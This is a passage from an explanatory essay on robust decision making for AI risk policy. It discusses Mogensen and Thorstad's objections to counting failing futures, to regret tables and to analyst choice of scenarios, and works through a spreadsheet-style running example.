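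Nobody seems to have published a study that tests competing AI policies against a large set of scenarios and searches for the conditions under which they fail. There are proposals to build a model that several think tanks could adapt. The technical work looks manageable, because the running example needs only a spreadsheet. Getting people with opposing views to agree on the factors and on what counts as failure would probably take much longer.

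### Do the counts hide probabilities?

Developers of robust decision making recommend policies that do well enough across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad ask what "a wide range" can mean without probabilities. If an analyst prefers drills to the cap because drills fail in 16 futures and the cap in 40, the analyst is giving every future the same weight, as if all 576 were equally likely. In 1972, three researchers who proposed an early measure of robustness acknowledged that it gives the same answers as assuming equal probabilities and scoring every outcome as either acceptable or not.

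Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply, which depends on what the futures represent. In the running example, each future is a set of stage probabilities. One can hold that the evidence is too thin to make any exact set the correct one, so a weight on a set isn't the probability that it is correct. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, particularly because the method's developers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct values exist. They find the objection harder to escape in the regret table, where each future is a way the world might go and exactly one of them will happen.

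Analysts can sometimes compare policies without counting the futures in which each one fails. In the running example, drills fail only in futures where the cap fails too, at either limit. Drills are therefore at least as likely as the cap to keep the risk within the limit, whatever probabilities anyone gives the futures. Where neither policy has this advantage, counts can still help analysts find the conditions under which a policy fails. At the 4% limit, drills fail only if all three stages are at their high values, and that remains true whether such futures make up 3% of the list or 30%. People then need only a rough judgement of whether that one condition is likely enough to worry about.

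Another problem is that a policy's regret depends on which other policies it is compared with. Suppose someone proposes a reckless policy R, which would gain 15 in Future 1 and lose 10, 10 and 40 in the others. The greatest regrets are now 16 for P, 19 for Q and 33 for R. Nobody would choose R, but adding it switches the recommendation from Q to P.

Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed limit on what counts as satisfactory. Adding R can't change whether P or Q stays within the limit in a given future. They also think regret is the wrong measure for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if it were unavoidable, but every policy would have a regret of zero. A regret table would likewise not show an AI disaster that no available policy could prevent, so it would give no reason to look for a better policy.

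The drawback of a fixed limit is that it ignores how far an option exceeds it. With a limit of 5, P and Q both pass in three of the four futures, and losing 20 counts the same as losing 7. Lempert and other developers of the method defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. Since both measures are easy to compute from the same runs, an analyst can report both and explain any disagreement.

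Counting the futures in which each policy is best gives a result that depends on how the policies are divided. Mogensen and Thorstad show this by comparing futures to voters. If a tax is best in 40% of futures and a tax with subsidies is best in 60%, the combined policy wins. But if the combined policy is split into a version with generous subsidies and one with modest subsidies, each best in 30%, the tax alone wins. Any policy can be split this way. Counting the futures in which a policy is good enough avoids the problem, because both variants can be good enough in the same future.

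### Who chooses the futures?

Critics can similarly object that whoever chooses the range of futures decides the result. An opponent of policy Q could add a fifth future in which Q loses 40 and P loses 5. Q's greatest regret would then be 35, and P would look like the cautious choice. Leaving out Future 4 would also favour P.

The analyst can answer by working out how likely the new future would have to be to change the choice. Suppose the government gives Future 4 a probability of 20% before anyone mentions the fifth, so Q is the better choice on average. The fifth future reverses that only if its probability is above about 2%. Its proposer has to defend a probability that high, which is much harder than describing something that might conceivably happen.

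It also helps to choose the futures before anyone sees the results, and to let opponents of each policy propose some. According to Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, the process is meant to promote learning and agreement among the people affected. Robalino and Lempert had run only a sample of futures, so they finished by searching the full space for ones that would overturn their recommendation. An analyst can hire someone to do this search, with a fee that depends on finding such a future.

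Widening the ranges until nobody objects doesn't work either. If each stage of the running example could have any probability from 0 to 1, so could the product. Even the adaptive policy would then fail in some futures, because halving C and capping A at 0.5 can still leave a risk of 25% when B and C would otherwise be certain. There may be no affordable policy that succeeds in every future. The people responsible would then have to decide which failures to accept, which is hard without some view of how likely each one is.
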